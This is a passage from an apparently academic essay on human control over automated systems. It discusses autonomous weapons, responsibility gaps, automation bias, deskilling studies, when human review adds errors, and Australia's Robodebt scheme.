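He attaches conditions to this. The people who deploy the weapon must understand it well enough to foresee roughly what it will do, so merely launching it isn't enough. He excludes weapons that go on learning in the field, and he assumes everyone is trying in good faith to obey the law. These conditions exclude many of the cases that worry critics, including weapons that behave in ways their users can't predict.

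### A weapon that cannot be recalled

Wood agrees with the 2014 chapter that people can have control without steering or watching, and that someone who sends out an unstoppable weapon may be responsible for what it does. Wood even describes off-the-loop weapons as "utterly outside of human control" during a deployment.

Wood could also agree that the leader lacks control, since she approved a policy and may know very little about the drones. The disagreement is about whether control exercised at one time can count as control over what happens later. An officer might understand her weapon and decide when, where and against what to use it, but be unable to stop it after launch. By the standard that Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio tentatively apply to the leader, the officer controls the weapon only until she launches it. For Wood, it is still under her meaningful control afterwards, because what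 it does follows from limits that she set.

Suppose the officer sends the anti-tank weapon into a valley at two in the morning and sets it to switch off at three. There are no farms or building sites nearby. At twenty past two the two armies agree to a truce. She wants to call the weapon back but can't, because it has no radio link. At half past two it destroys a tank and kills the crew.

Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio can say that she had no control over the weapon at half past two, since she wanted it to stop and couldn't stop it. Wood can say that it did exactly what she sent it to do. But that was what she wanted at two o'clock, and she no longer wanted it when the crew died. If control means setting and achieving goals, she had lost the ability to change her goal.

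Wood has a good reply, which is that artillery works the same way. If the truce had begun while a shell was in the air, nobody would say that the gunner had no control over her gun. He accepts that people need to take more precautions as the time and distance between launch and impact increase, but denies that distance itself destroys control.

The longer the delay, the more likely the officer is to want to cancel the attack. Suppose that in any hour there is a 1% chance of something happening that would make her want to cancel, and that what happens in one hour doesn't affect the next. The chance that the weapon will outlast her wish to use it is then 1% if it stays active for an hour, about 21% (1 − 0.99²⁴) for a day, and more than 99.9% for thirty days (720 hours). A shell that is in the air for a minute is a fair comparison for the weapon in the valley, but not for a weapon that waits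 there for a month.

Wood also mentions anti-tank mines as weapons that people control without watching them. A mine with no timer can stay dangerous for decades after a war ends, when the army that laid it no longer wants to destroy anything there. The comparison works much better for mines that disarm themselves. His limits on time are more important to his argument than his other limits, because only they protect the officer if she later changes her mind.

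He might answer that someone who lays a mine without a timer controls it but uses that control negligently. If so, the disagreement is partly about words, since Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio use "control" for a power that a person still has. But it matters in practice, because on their view a country that wants to control its weapons in flight has to build in a way to stop them, whereas on Wood's view it may choose tight limits instead and avoid giving the enemy a radio link to attack.

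### Extending the will and offloading it

Wood calls a system *will-extending* if it helps a person do what she has decided to do, and *will-offloading* if she leaves the decision to it. The weapon in the valley extends the officer's will. Wood's main example of offloading is software that recommends targets to military analysts. The software can't attack anything by itself, and a person always makes the final choice.

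This reverses the usual ranking, in which a weapon with a human in the loop is under more control than one without. Wood's reason is that the analyst sees the software's recommendation first, and it then affects how she thinks about everything else. If she trusts the software more than herself, she will tend to do what it recommends. An officer launching an off-the-loop weapon knows that she will soon be unable to control it, so she has to think in advance about what it might hit. Wood's analyst may lose control even though she can reject every strike, unlike the leader imagined by Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio, who loses it because she has no override.

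Wood considers the objection that a commander who sets up the recommending software is doing the same as an officer who sets up a weapon, since both choose the criteria for targets and leave the rest to others. He replies that the officer has made the real decision by the time she launches the weapon, whereas the software supplies a decision and people get involved only afterwards. This answers the objection for the analyst, but less clearly for the commander, who may have thought as carefully about his criteria as the officer did about hers.

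The distinction also depends more on how people use a machine than on its type. An officer in a hurry might launch the anti-tank weapon with its factory settings, without looking at a map of the valley. An analyst might write down her own assessment before opening the recommendation. Wood partly accepts this, writing that design and training affect whether such software makes someone a better judge or a cog in a machine. If so, nobody can certify a weapon as will-extending before knowing who will use it and how much time they will have.

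### Responsibility gaps

Whether the officer has "enough" control depends on what the control is for. A common answer is that somebody should have enough control to be responsible if things go wrong. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn threaten this. People normally blame the operator of a machine if she misuses it and the manufacturer if it is defective. But a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory changes its own behaviour, so neither may be able to predict what it does. If it is unfair to hold people responsible for what they couldn't control, there may be nobody to hold responsible.

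Matthias thought some tasks were too complicated for anything simpler than such machines, so he didn't conclude that people should give them up. In 2007, Robert Sparrow drew a stricter conclusion about autonomous weapons. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva 2024) discusses similar claims about self-driving cars that make errors their developers could not reasonably have predicted.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, reject the whole idea, as they had in an earlier paper. They define a responsibility gap as a case in which an artificial agent, such as an autonomous machine or a corporation, does something for which blame is fitting, although no human being can be blamed for it. They then argue that there can't be any such case:

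1. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone.
2. If there is a reason to do something, it must be possible to do it.
3. So if blame is fitting, it must be possible to blame someone.
4. So blame can't be fitting when there is nobody to blame.

Someone could reject step 2. A woman who treated her brother badly seems to have a reason to apologise to him even after he has died, when she no longer can. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks could reply that she instead has a reason to regret that she can't apologise. Even if they are right, their argument rules out only a shortage of deserved blame. It doesn't rule out a case in which nobody is to blame for a death and the family can get no explanation. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) treats the lack of anyone to blame and of anyone who can account for what happened as separate gaps.

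Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also try to explain why so many people believe in responsibility gaps. People looking for a culprit may forget that some harms are accidents. In other cases someone is to blame indirectly. They distinguish *operators*, who contribute directly to what a machine or organisation does, from *enablers*, such as designers, manufacturers and regulators, who make it possible. If a worker is hurt because the safety officers failed to install a guard, the people running the machine have an excuse but the safety officers don't. A self-driving car has no operators, but its engineers may have been negligent. The leader with her drones is also an enabler, which would explain why she can be responsible for drones she doesn't control.

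Sparrow supported his view by pointing out that a human soldier who did what an autonomous weapon did would face war crimes charges. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that a machine without moral understanding is more like a young child, whom nobody blames. The comparison illustrates their point about enablers, because if a young child shot someone, people would ask which adult had left a gun within reach.

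Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, goes further and argues that there is an abundance of responsibility where others see a gap. Having many contributors makes it harder to show that any one of them made a difference. Van de Poel and Sand (2023), in *Responsibility beyond control*, discuss a case in which three people, unaware of each other, each pour a chemical into a lake, and any two of the doses would have poisoned it. None of them could have saved the lake by holding back, so on Fischer and Ravizza's condition for control over consequences, none of them seems responsible. Van de Poel and Sand find this plainly wrong. They suggest it may be enough that the person's action would have made the difference in some possible situation, such as one in which only one other person poured, though they admit this may be too weak. But engineers who each contributed one of several faults to a program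 could not escape responsibility just because the other faults would have caused the crash anyway.

### Control gaps

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think that the real problem is a *control gap*, which a machine has when its actual control falls short of the moral control it should have or imitate. They use "moral control" to mean roughly Fischer and Ravizza's guidance control, applied to moral reasons. A machine may not have this ability, but people can build it to behave as if it did.

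How much control a person or machine should have depends on risk. A drunk driver has a control gap, meaning less control than he should have, because alcohol makes him too dangerous to other people, even if he gets home without hitting anyone. A sober, careful driver who causes a fatal accident because the sun is in her eyes has no control gap, because some risk of this kind is acceptable. Likewise, a machine has a control gap if it exposes people to more risk than is acceptable for a machine of its type, whether or not it has hurt anyone.

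Critics have objected that this would permit any machine that makes fewer mistakes than people do. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that the standard for machines may be stricter. People excuse certain human weaknesses because nobody can get rid of them, but they needn't excuse a fault that a machine's designers could have removed.

People can close a control gap in two general ways. They can increase the control that the machine has, by making it a moral agent or by letting operators correct it in light of the relevant reasons. Or they can reduce the control that it needs by making it less dangerous. This can be done with engineering, such as barriers and automatic cut-outs, or with rules about where and when the machine may be used, such as keeping drones away from built-up areas.

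Wood's limits belong mostly to the second approach, and a recall button belongs to the first. By this standard, the officer doesn't have to choose between the two approaches on principle. If the valley is empty and the weapon switches off after an hour, the risk may be acceptable without a button. If the weapon stays active for a month, the risk is probably too high, however well she understands it. This standard seems a better guide to whether she should launch the weapon than asking whether she "really" controls it in flight.

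But the standard can count a machine as sufficiently controlled even when nobody can stop it. For example, an airport train with no driver and no emergency button may have no control gap if it has carried passengers safely for thirty years, even though the passengers cannot stop it once the doors close.

It is also unclear who decides which risks are acceptable. Only the people who live at the edge of the valley will be there at half past two, and they, the officer and her government may all have different views.

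Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue that the enablers have a duty to make sure there are no control gaps. If a machine has a gap, they have failed in this duty and should in principle be blamed, on this view, even before anything goes wrong. But blame doesn't seem to follow in every case. Engineers might test a hospital robot by every known method and still miss a danger that nobody could have foreseen. The robot would have a control gap because it would expose patients to an unacceptable risk, but Veluwenkamp and Hindriks themselves count ignorance as an excuse when a person isn't to blame for it.

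In 2024 they set aside the practical difficulty of finding out who is to blame for what a complicated machine does, because they thought the concept of a responsibility gap was meant to capture something deeper. In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, Veluwenkamp (2025) proposes to replace that concept with two others. An *epistemic responsibility gap* is the difficulty of identifying who is to blame, and a *control misalignment* is a fault in how control is distributed.

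The word "distribution" is an improvement, because the wrong people can have control even when there is plenty of it. Suppose a bank's head office sets the rules for its lending software and doesn't let branches change them, but holds branch managers responsible for bad loans. Better records of who wrote each rule would close the epistemic gap, but the managers would still be responsible for loans made under rules they can't change.

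### Taking responsibility before having control

These arguments are mostly about blame for things that have already happened. Van de Poel and Sand are more interested in responsibility for what happens next, such as a bus company director's responsibility for her passengers' safety. She needs to know a workable way of keeping them safe in normal circumstances, and to be able to monitor it and step in if necessary. In practice, she hires qualified drivers and has the buses inspected. She doesn't have to be able to keep passengers safe whatever happens, since she can't prevent every storm or terrorist attack. If an accident happens despite these precautions, she may still have done everything her responsibility required.

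On this view, someone who delegates needs to keep less control, which is close to Kuflik's background oversight. The director doesn't drive and couldn't stop a particular bus on the motorway, but the drivers can brake, so somebody has an override even if she doesn't. The officer's weapon has no driver who could override it. If she tries to meet the same standard, she can supervise how her unit chooses and limits its targets, but not what happens between two and three in the valley.

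Van de Poel and Sand add that people can sometimes take on a responsibility before they have the control it requires. Their example is a resident who worries about dangerous traffic in her neighbourhood. It would be unfair for others to hold her responsible for the danger, since she can't lower the speed limit or install traffic lights. But if the council does nothing, she can reasonably make it her responsibility as long as she can expect to gain some control, for example by organising her neighbours or running for the council. She must then try to gain that control.

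The leader who approved the drones has a stronger reason to do this than the resident. Van de Poel and Sand think taking responsibility may even be morally required, depending on how serious the problem is, whether the person has special abilities to deal with it, and how she is connected to it. The leader helped to create the problem and has authority over it, so she can't excuse herself by saying the drones have no shut-down button. She ought to have one installed, or have the drones limited so tightly that she doesn't need one.

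But efforts to gain control can also introduce new dangers. Van de Poel and Sand mention geoengineering, which might give people more control over the climate but also create risks they can't control. The leader's button has the same problem on a smaller scale.

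## Whether people can use the control they keep

A shut-down button is no use to the leader unless she can tell that her drones have gone wrong and press it in time. If control is a capacity, whether she has it is partly a factual question, and researchers can test it much as they might test whether someone can swim. They can give people a machine to supervise, let it make mistakes, and count how many the people correct.

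### Bainbridge's operator

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people might do badly in such a test. She wrote mainly about industrial plants where a computer runs the process and an operator watches, taking over if something goes wrong. Designers often automate because they think operators are unreliable, but they leave operators the tasks that nobody has worked out how to automate. Operators therefore have to make rare, difficult interventions without the routine work that used to prepare them.

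An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to keep correcting. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a computer run the process may be a novice again when he takes over. He also takes over only when something is wrong, which is when he needs more skill than usual.

The operator also needs to know what the process is doing. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand might come into the control room up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for this. Someone who takes over from a computer in an emergency doesn't have time to do that.

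Bainbridge cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if very little happened on it. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. An alarm can monitor the readings instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working.

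If the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, he also can't check those decisions as the computer makes them. He can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called monitoring the computer in this situation an impossible task.

Bainbridge's argument exposes a weakness in the comparison with a tennis player, who can stop watching her racket because she has mastered the stroke. The player stays skilled because she keeps playing, whereas plant operators who had mastered their process stopped practising once they delegated it. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. A company could therefore control a plant for twenty years and then lose that control when its older staff retire, even if nobody changes the machine.

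Bainbridge recommended safeguards rather than an end to automation. Operators can run the process by hand for a short time in each shift or practise on a simulator. The machine can shut itself down if stopping the process is cheap and simple. She thought people should not build a process that can fail within seconds if nobody can build a reliable automatic response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. People can often preserve the capacity for control, but this takes regular practice, and the most successful systems may need the most training because their operators so rarely get to intervene.

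### Taking over from the machine

Air accidents show how a takeover can fail, but not how often it does. The New Atlantis' *The Tools of Their Tools*, a review of Nicholas Carr's book *The Glass Cage*, recounts two from 2009. In February, the crew of a turboprop approaching Buffalo received a warning that the plane was about to stall. The autopilot disconnected, as designed. The captain pulled back on the controls when he should have pushed forward, which caused the stall. All 49 people on board and one person on the ground died. A few months later, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of an Airbus flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, and its autopilot also disconnected. The first officer pulled back on the controls and kept doing so while the stall warnings sounded. All 228 people on board died.

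Both crews had working controls and were using them, so they had an override in the ordinary sense, but they could not use it well. Slow reactions don't explain either crash. The captain near Buffalo responded to the warning, but with the wrong movement. The Airbus crew had about four minutes before the aircraft hit the sea, but French investigators concluded that they had suffered "a total loss of cognitive control of the situation".

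Having plenty of time to intervene doesn't help people who aren't monitoring the system. In 1995, damage to a GPS antenna caused the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* to give false positions. The ship drifted off course for more than thirty hours, despite clear signs that the system had failed, and ran onto a sandbank. Like the safety driver in Tempe, who had about six seconds to intervene, the ship's officers were able to intervene but not ready to.

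Carr blames accidents like these on automation, which he thinks has eroded pilots' skills. The two crashes fit his explanation but can't establish it, because pilots who always fly by hand sometimes stall their aircraft too. To judge how well crews take over, we would also need to know how often they succeed, and successful takeovers rarely make the news. Automation has tended to make flying safer overall, as The New Atlantis accepts, so passengers may be better off even if pilots have lost some of their capacity to take over.

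### Losing the skill

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues looked directly for a loss of skill. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that may turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four centres in Poland introduced AI that marks suspected growths on the screen. After that, the AI was on or off depending on the appointment date. The researchers could therefore compare examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience.

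Before the doctors started using the AI, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, when they worked without it, the figure was 145 of 648 (22.4%). The fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

But other things changed besides the AI. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 examinations in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. The doctors may have hurried, but the researchers had no data on how long they spent looking. The patients may also have differed in ways that the adjustment missed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, gave several reasons to be cautious about blaming AI alone in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead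 to a loss of skills* (2025).

Another reason for doubt is that the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients even when the AI was on, compared with 28.4% before it was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI by comparing it with doctors whom exposure to AI had already made worse. That is possible, but the rates with and without AI would also both be lower if the later patients had fewer adenomas. The difference between 28.4% and 25.3% was not statistically significant after adjustment, so it can't show which explanation is right.

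If AI did cause the fall, it probably wasn't for Bainbridge's reason. The doctors still performed 648 examinations without AI in the second period, nearly as many as before, so they hadn't stopped practising. Three months also seems too short for them to forget something they had done for 28 years. Budzyń and colleagues suppose that the doctors came to rely on the AI and were less motivated and focused without it. If so, they had lost a habit of attention rather than a skill, and regular practice without the machine would not be enough to fix the problem.

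Doctors may also learn from AI. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a study by Okumura and colleagues, describes their results as a reassuring signal. Whether people learn may depend on what the machine leaves them to do. Carr points out that early spell checkers highlighted a mistake and left the writer to correct it, so people learned from them, whereas autocorrect changes the word before the writer notices the mistake. Software that marks a suspicious patch of bowel is more like the spell checker, as long as the doctor also looks at the rest of the screen.

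### Bad advice accepted and good advice rejected

Even an attentive reviewer may give a machine's recommendation too much or too little weight. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject such output in favour of one's own judgement, even when the machine is more reliable.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, measured both with an aircraft-identification task. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. They then usually received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education.

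Participants answered before they saw the advice, which matters because a person who agrees with a wrong suggestion might have made the same mistake alone. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on automation bias in pathology, describes a stricter measure that counts only the cases in which someone gives up a right answer for the machine's wrong one.

Members of the public switched to follow wrong AI advice in 9% of the analysed trials, and cadets did so in 3.9%. These percentages seem to include trials in which the advice was right, so people must have followed a larger share of the wrong advice than these figures. People rejected right advice more often than they followed wrong advice.

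Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training may explain why they did better, though they say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task, identifying 77% of the aircraft correctly in the practice rounds, while the public identified 52%, hardly better than guessing. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart has little reason to prefer her own answer, so taking the advice may be sensible. This supports Bainbridge's view that people need to be able to do a task themselves to check a machine that does it.

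The cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often when the researchers described the source of the advice as extensively tested (8.5%) as when they described it as still in testing (4.6%). The public hardly distinguished between the two descriptions. Kahn and colleagues see this as evidence that the cadets' trust was better calibrated. That trust was reasonable given what the cadets had been told, but the researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, so the description was unrelated to its accuracy. A bank employee who trusts her software because the supplier calls it thoroughly tested may be in the same position.

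Rejecting good advice can be just as harmful. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress.

People are also less likely to use their control when doing so takes effort. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants checked suggestions for labelling data. According to the summary in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), participants were less likely to correct mistakes that the researchers attributed to an AI if correcting them took extra work. People with a more favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer mistakes. An employee who can approve a decision with one click but has to write a paragraph to change it is therefore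 likely to miss errors she could have caught.

People do better on tasks they know and care about. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without it. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks they had no stake in and knew nothing about, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing something like their real work found either much weaker evidence of bias or none. Since online workers earn more by finishing quickly, some experiments may have measured indifference to the answer rather than trust in the machine.

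But organisations often introduce AI to help people who aren't experts. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that AI suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists, and that biased suggestions greatly reduced the benefit. Junior doctors and non-specialists also agree with wrong suggestions more often, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. So the doctors who benefit most from AI may also be the least able to supervise it.

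### When human review adds errors

Suppose a system decides 10,000 cases and gets 200 of them wrong. A reviewer looks at every case and reverses 60% of the wrong decisions and only 5% of the right ones. She corrects 120 errors and leaves 80. But she also reverses 490 of the 9,800 right decisions, so the number of errors rises from 200 to 570.

To see when review helps, let *e* be the system's error rate, *r* the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer reverses, and *w* the share of right decisions that she reverses. Suppose also that each case has only two possible decisions, so reversing a wrong one always makes it right and reversing a right one always makes it wrong. In *N* cases, the system makes *eN* errors. The reviewer removes *reN* of them and adds *w*(1 − *e*)*N* new ones, so she reduces the total only if:

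*r* × *e* > *w* × (1 − *e*)

In the example, the left side is 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.012 and the right side is 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.049. Catching more of the system's errors would not be enough, because even if she caught all 200, she would still add 490. At her present rate of catching errors, she would have to reverse fewer than about 1.2% of the correct decisions to reduce the total number of errors.

The same reviewer would reduce errors if the system were less accurate. If it got 1,000 cases wrong, she would leave 400 of those errors and add 450 (5% of the 9,000 correct cases), for a total of 850. Her review leaves the number of errors unchanged when the system's error rate, *e*, equals *w*/(*r* + *w*), which for her is about 7.7%. If the supplier cuts the software's error rate from 10% to 2%, she goes from reducing errors to adding them, even though she reviews as well as before.

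She may also catch a smaller share of the errors once the software improves. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

One solution is to show her only the doubtful cases. Suppose the software flags 540 cases, of which 140 are wrong. She corrects 84 of them and wrongly changes 20 of the 400 right ones, so the total number of wrong decisions falls from 200 to 136. Her skill hasn't changed, but about 26% of the decisions she now sees are wrong, rather than 2%. This works only if the software is good at flagging its likely mistakes, and she never sees the 60 wrong decisions it doesn't flag.

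Some errors are also worse than others. A benefits office does more harm by wrongly stopping a disabled man's income than by paying someone for a week too long. When the reviewer looks at all 10,000 cases, she removes 120 errors and adds 490, so her review reduces the total harm if the errors she removes are on average more than about four times as bad as those she adds. People may also want a human review, or have a legal right to one, for reasons other than accuracy.

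*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that allows a rough version of this calculation for real reviewers. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were right, to win the radiologists' trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Someone who accepted every suggestion would have been right about 70% of those 40 mammograms. The last column of the table gives an estimate of how often the radiologists would have been right about the same 40, calculated by weighting their two success rates 70 to 30.

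| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong | Right overall (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

On this estimate, only the very experienced radiologists did better than the suggestions alone, by about one percentage point. Wrong suggestions misled all three groups, but even the very experienced radiologists departed from almost a fifth of the right ones. If they behaved the same way with a system that was right 90% of the time, they would be right only about 79% of the time. They might behave differently, since the researchers chose the error rate and invented the product. But the estimate suggests that when a hospital promises a doctor will check every result, it should say how often that doctor is right when she disagrees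 with the machine.

### Feeling in control

People can also feel that they have lost control when they haven't, or feel in control of something they can't affect. If Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio are right that delegation need not reduce control, some fear of automation is mistaken. That fear might come from a bias towards direct control, where people feel in control only when they take part. Evidence for this bias would have to show that people are uneasy even when they can still correct the machine.

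Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, studied how automation affects the *sense of agency*, the feeling of controlling one's actions and their effects. Thirteen people from a French aerospace laboratory, none with particular expertise in flying, supervised a simulated aircraft. Avoiding another aircraft meant choosing a new heading, entering it and pressing a button to carry it out. At the lowest level of automation, the participant did all of this. At the second level, the computer chose the heading, and at the third it also entered it. At the highest level, the computer did everything and the participant only watched.

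After each block of trials, participants rated how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre. They also estimated the delay between the command and a message saying whether it had worked. This was an indirect measure of the same feeling, because people tend to perceive the interval between their own voluntary action and its effect as shorter than it really is. The more the computer did, the less the participants felt they had caused the manoeuvre, and the longer the delay seemed to them.

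The experiment by Berberian and colleagues shows that the feeling of control declines as people do less, but not that the feeling is mistaken. Participants who only watched had not caused the manoeuvre. They had also lost the button, so they could no longer decide whether the manoeuvre took place. Because the experiment removed the activity and the capacity together, we can't tell which of them people missed. A better test would let some participants watch with a working override and others without one. The researchers also did not ask participants whether they disliked automation, and left it to future research to find out whether people who feel more in control perform better.

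Later work suggests that a machine's reliability matters as well as taking part. *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control* found that operators' feeling of control and their willingness to accept a machine's help both depended on how reliable the machine was.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested what people choose rather than what they feel. In their first study, 288 participants predicted the percentile ranks of 20 school pupils in a maths test, and earned more money for better predictions. They learned that they could use a statistical model's predictions instead, which were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% of those who could not change the model's predictions chose to use it, compared with 76% of those who could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles and 73% of those who could overrule it for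 10 of the 20 pupils.

A second study, with 816 people online, varied how much they could adjust the predictions. Of those who could change nothing, 47% chose the model, compared with 71% of those who could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, 71% of those who could adjust by up to 5, and 68% of those who could adjust by up to 2. The model is typically wrong by 17.5 percentiles, so an adjustment of 2 gives people very little power over it, yet almost as many people chose the model with that limit as with a limit of 10. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people wanted some control over the result, but not necessarily more of it.

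This finding is the best evidence here for a bias towards direct control, because people seemed to care more about taking part than about how much difference they could make. A company could misuse that bias to get customers to accept its software by giving them a slider that barely changes the result, like a pedestrian button that isn't connected to the traffic lights.

Participants who could adjust the model slightly made better predictions and earned more, because more of them used it. Their adjustments did not necessarily improve its predictions, and Dietvorst and colleagues point out that people often make an algorithm's forecasts worse when they change them. A tight limit on adjustments reduces that damage, and may be an easier way to manage a poor reviewer than training her.

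The studies don't show that people are biased against machines, because participants in a further study also preferred another person's predictions when they could modify them. Earlier work by the same researchers found that most people chose an algorithm over their own judgement when they knew nothing about its performance, but turned against it after seeing it make mistakes. The studies also don't separate direct control from an override, because a participant who can change a prediction has both. Some may have wanted to be able to change predictions only in case one was absurd, which is a reason to want control as a capacity. Participants were predicting strangers' test scores for a few dollars at most, so the results may not apply to a patient who is afraid of a robot surgeon.

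Kahn and colleagues' survey results also suggest that distrust of AI is more than a wish to do things oneself. The cadets were more enthusiastic about AI's benefits than the public, but more worried about its dangers. On balance, the public agreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the cadets disagreed, so the cadets' worry seems to be partly about whether AI works. Asking people whether they want more control over AI would not show whether they want to do things themselves, because someone who says yes may want to take part in its decisions or only to be able to overturn them.

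## Who has control when decisions about people are automated

A bank employee who overturns her software's refusal of a loan is using the bank's control over its lending. The applicant can only hope that she will. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio accept that control belongs to particular people, since on their account university staff would have no control over corridor lights that administrators alone had chosen. People who apply for loans or claim benefits are nearly always in the same position, because they didn't choose the software that assesses them and nobody will ask them whether to keep it.

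### The bank and the applicant

Suppose a bank with 200 branches replaces its loan officers with a program. Head office had always issued rules, but some officers were stricter than others and a few did favours for friends. Now, if head office raises the minimum income for a loan one afternoon, every branch will apply the new figure the next morning. The bank has more control over its lending. But an applicant can no longer explain to an officer that she earned little last year because she was on maternity leave, and the online form has no box for it.

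Talking to the officer gave her a way to get a relevant fact into the decision, but it didn't give her control, because he could ignore her.

If the bank publishes its rule, the applicant can pay off her credit card, wait until her income passes the threshold, and apply when she knows she will succeed. She couldn't have planned like that when the decision depended on an officer's mood. By Chin and colleagues' definition, automation would then have given her more control too, because she could reliably achieve her goal of getting a loan. In practice, lenders usually keep their scoring rules secret, partly to stop applicants from gaming them.

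A machine can do harm while under human control if its deployer gains control and the decision subject loses it. Hipólito and Podosky (2025), in *Beyond control*, argue that AI remains subject to control, and that the real concern is who exerts it, since their motives may not match the public interest. They think that stories about AI being out of control distract people from governing it. Their point about power can hold even if some AI systems do escape control. It fits Robodebt, the Australian government's attempt to collect debts from people who had received benefits.

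### Robodebt

The scheme began in 2015 as a budget measure. According to *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), the government wanted to recover supposed overpayments dating back to the 2010–11 financial year, and relied heavily on "income averaging" to find them. The benefits depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office's records often showed only what an employer had paid her over a whole year. The software divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as her earnings in every fortnight.

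Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed A$500 a fortnight for the second half. Suppose also that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight (the real rates were more complicated). She earned nothing while she was claiming, so she was entitled to all the money. But her tax record shows A$26,000 for the year, which the software turns into A$1,000 a fortnight. On that assumption, her benefit should have been:

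500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$50

The software concludes that the government overpaid her by A$450 in each of 13 fortnights. She gets a bill for A$5,850, although she owes nothing. Averaging is safe only for people whose earnings hardly vary, but many people claim benefits because their earnings have changed.

Before the scheme, a compliance officer looked into a mismatch between the two sets of records and might ask the employer for details. The government automated most of this work. The software found the mismatch and sent a letter, and the recipient had to explain the difference. If she didn't reply, or couldn't prove what she had earned, the software calculated the debt from the average. By the end of 2016 the government was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*. Staff had previously handled about that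 many cases in a year.

The government could have stopped Robodebt at any time. Officials had an override because they could recalculate or cancel a particular debt, and ministers had the power of reversal because they could end the scheme. The public was criticising Robodebt heavily by the end of 2016, but the government continued until November 2019, when it announced that it would no longer raise debts solely on the basis of averaged income. The automation did not prevent this change, which required no new technology. The harm went on for years because the people with control did not use it to stop the scheme.

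A defender of the direct-control version could object that the trouble began when officers stopped checking each case. This is partly right, because the officers' limited time had kept down the number of false debts, and people who had done the work by hand knew what could go wrong. One of them, Colleen Taylor, wrote to the head of her department in early 2017 to warn that the system was raising debts people did not owe. But staff had sometimes averaged incomes themselves, and a debt calculated with the wrong rule is just as false when a person does the calculation. Taylor also couldn't stop the system, even though she understood the problem.

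Recipients had much less power. They could enter their past earnings online, if they could still find payslips from up to six years earlier. They could also ask the department to review a debt, then appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which was independent and could overturn government decisions. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that the tribunal's lower level ruled against income averaging many times, yet the scheme continued. Those rulings were not public, and the department did not take the cases to the higher level, where a decision would have been public. A recipient who won her appeal cleared her own debt, but the next person to receive a letter had no way to learn of the ruling.

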